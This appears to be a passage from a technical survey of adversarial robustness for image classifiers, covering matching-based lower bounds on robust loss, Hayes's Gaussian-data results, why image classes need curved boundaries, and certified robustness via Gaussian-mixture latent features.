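For Gaussian data, we can compare a trained classifier with the best possible one. Bhagoji and colleagues tried to do the same for images using their matching theorem. They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and formed as many pairs as possible of images from opposite classes that an ℓ2 adversary could confuse. This matching gives the lowest loss any classifier can achieve on those images.

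They compared this minimum with the loss of adversarially trained networks. The networks' loss stayed above the minimum, and the gap widened as the radius grew. Training no longer converged beyond a radius of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. The gap was especially large on CIFAR-10. Its two classes are further apart than those of the other datasets, so the minimum stays low up to a larger radius, yet training failed at the smallest radius of the three. The true gaps may be wider, since a stronger attack could raise the networks' loss.

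Both figures are for the same images, so poor generalisation can't explain the gap. Either the networks could not represent a good enough boundary or training did not find one.

However, a classifier that reaches the minimum on a finite sample may not be robust on new images. In the earlier Gaussian example with 100 weak coordinates, even a large sample almost certainly contains no confusable pairs, so the matching method would give a minimum loss of zero, which no classifier can achieve on new data. Real images are much less spread out than Gaussian noise, so the method is probably less misleading for them, but the minimum may still be far too optimistic a target for networks.

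### A Gaussian result that fails on photographs

Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, warns against assuming that Gaussian results carry over to images. In the main example, a linear classifier learns to separate two one-dimensional Gaussian classes with means ±1 and variance 1, while an adversary moves each training example by up to 20, enough to put practically every example deep inside the other class. The classifier still reaches a standard accuracy of 84.06%, close to the best possible 84.13%.

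With 100 coordinates, each with mean ±1, accuracy was perfect at radii up to 4 and became unstable at 10. By contrast, when the adversary could change every pixel by half its range, a residual network on CIFAR-10 never rose above 10% standard accuracy, which is chance for ten classes.

The one-dimensional classifier is sign(θx), which is the Bayes classifier for any positive weight θ. With the linear loss that Hayes analyses, each step on average lowers a positive θ by (ε − μ) times the step size and raises a negative θ by (ε + μ) times the step size. The upward steps are larger, so θ is positive more often than negative.

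Because the steps balance, θ is positive for a fraction (ε + μ)/(2ε) of the time. This is 83% at ε = 1.5, which matches an example in the paper, but only 52.5% at ε = 20. At ε = 20, stopping a step earlier or later could easily have produced the opposite classifier, which has an accuracy of 16%.

The contrast with CIFAR-10 therefore comes as much from the classifier as from the data. In both cases the adversary is so strong that hardly any classifier can beat guessing under attack. On the one-dimensional data, training pushes θ towards 0, but a tiny positive θ labels unaltered inputs just as well as a large one. On CIFAR-10, an adversary who can change each pixel by half its range can turn any photograph almost uniformly grey, so a network that answers at random or always gives the same label is a sensible solution to the training problem. Hayes's general warning still holds, and the shape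 of the classes is a stronger reason for it.

### Why images need a curved boundary

If two image classes followed Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no classifier could be more accurate than the best linear one. But when Fawzi and colleagues separated 4s from 5s, flexible classifiers made far fewer mistakes than a linear one, so even digits don't fit this model. A single Gaussian is an even less plausible description of photographs of one kind of animal, because they vary in pose, colour and background.

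Robustness can require a more complicated boundary than accuracy does. Mądry and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of a straight line that separates two sets of points but cuts through the squares of allowed changes around them. Four points are enough to show the effect. The horizontal axis perfectly separates positive points at (0, 0.1) and (4, 0.1) from negative points at (2, −0.1) and (6, −0.1).

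The negative point at (2, −0.1) is only 0.2 below the line joining the positive points, so no linear classifier can protect all four points against an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.1 or more. Points of opposite classes are 2 apart, though, so a nonlinear boundary can protect them against any attack of radius below 1.

Extra decision boundary increases robust error between overlapping Gaussian clouds, but not in the four-point example, where it runs through empty space. Most photographs of different classes seem to be well separated at the usual perturbation radius, so they are more like the four points, or like the clustered data on which the nearest-cluster rule beats every linear classifier.

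The theorem of Dobriban and colleagues is therefore compatible with the gains that Mądry and colleagues saw from larger networks. It applies to classes whose best boundary is flat. Image classes need a curved boundary, and a network must have enough capacity to represent it.

Size may have benefits on images other than a better boundary. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, wider networks were more accurate, but their answers were no harder to change. Larger networks may also be easier to train, as the failure of the smallest MNIST networks suggests. The law of robustness concerns the size a network needs to fit noisy training labels smoothly, whereas these experiments measure accuracy on new images.

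### Turning photographs into Gaussian clouds

A network can also do the curved part of the work first, by converting images into data for which a simple rule is nearly optimal. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, start with an encoder, a pretrained network that turns each image into a list of numbers called features. They adjust it so that the features of each class form something close to a single Gaussian cloud, and then fit a mean μᵢ and covariance Σᵢ to each class. An image with features z gets the label with the highest score

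−(z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ) − ln det Σᵢ + 2 ln πᵢ,

where πᵢ is the share of class i. This is the Bayes classifier for Gaussian classes with different covariances.

The rule comes with a certified radius, within which the label provably cannot change. For a flat boundary, this radius is m/(2c), where m is the gap between the two highest scores and 2c is the rate at which that gap can shrink as the features move. For example, if two equally common classes have means ±1 and variance 1, and the feature value is 2, the scores differ by 8 and c is 2. The certified radius is then 2, exactly the distance to the boundary at 0. When the boundary curves towards the input, the formula gives a smaller radius.

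To get a radius for the image itself, we divide by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the encoder stretches small changes near that image.

On CIFAR-10, the method has a standard accuracy of 90.1%. Its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is 78.2%, compared with 60.2% for the best earlier method in the comparison. At a radius of 1, the lead shrinks to one percentage point, 40.5% against 39.5%. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy at a radius of 1 is 45.7%, well below the 67.0% of the best method based on diffusion models. However, it takes about 3 minutes per image instead of 36.

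Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant from samples, so these figures do not prove robustness. The true constant may be larger, which would make the guaranteed radius smaller.

The features are also only approximately Gaussian. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most κ between the features' distribution and a Gaussian, then certified accuracy is at most √(κ/2) lower than it would be with exactly Gaussian features. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 percentage points requires κ to be at most 0.005, which is difficult with many features. With 500 independent features that each contribute just 0.001, κ is 0.5 and the bound on the loss is 50 points.

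The classification rule at the end of this pipeline needs little capacity, and it would be linear if the covariances were equal. But the encoder is a large network that had already gone through adversarial training before Emmanouilidis and colleagues adapted it.
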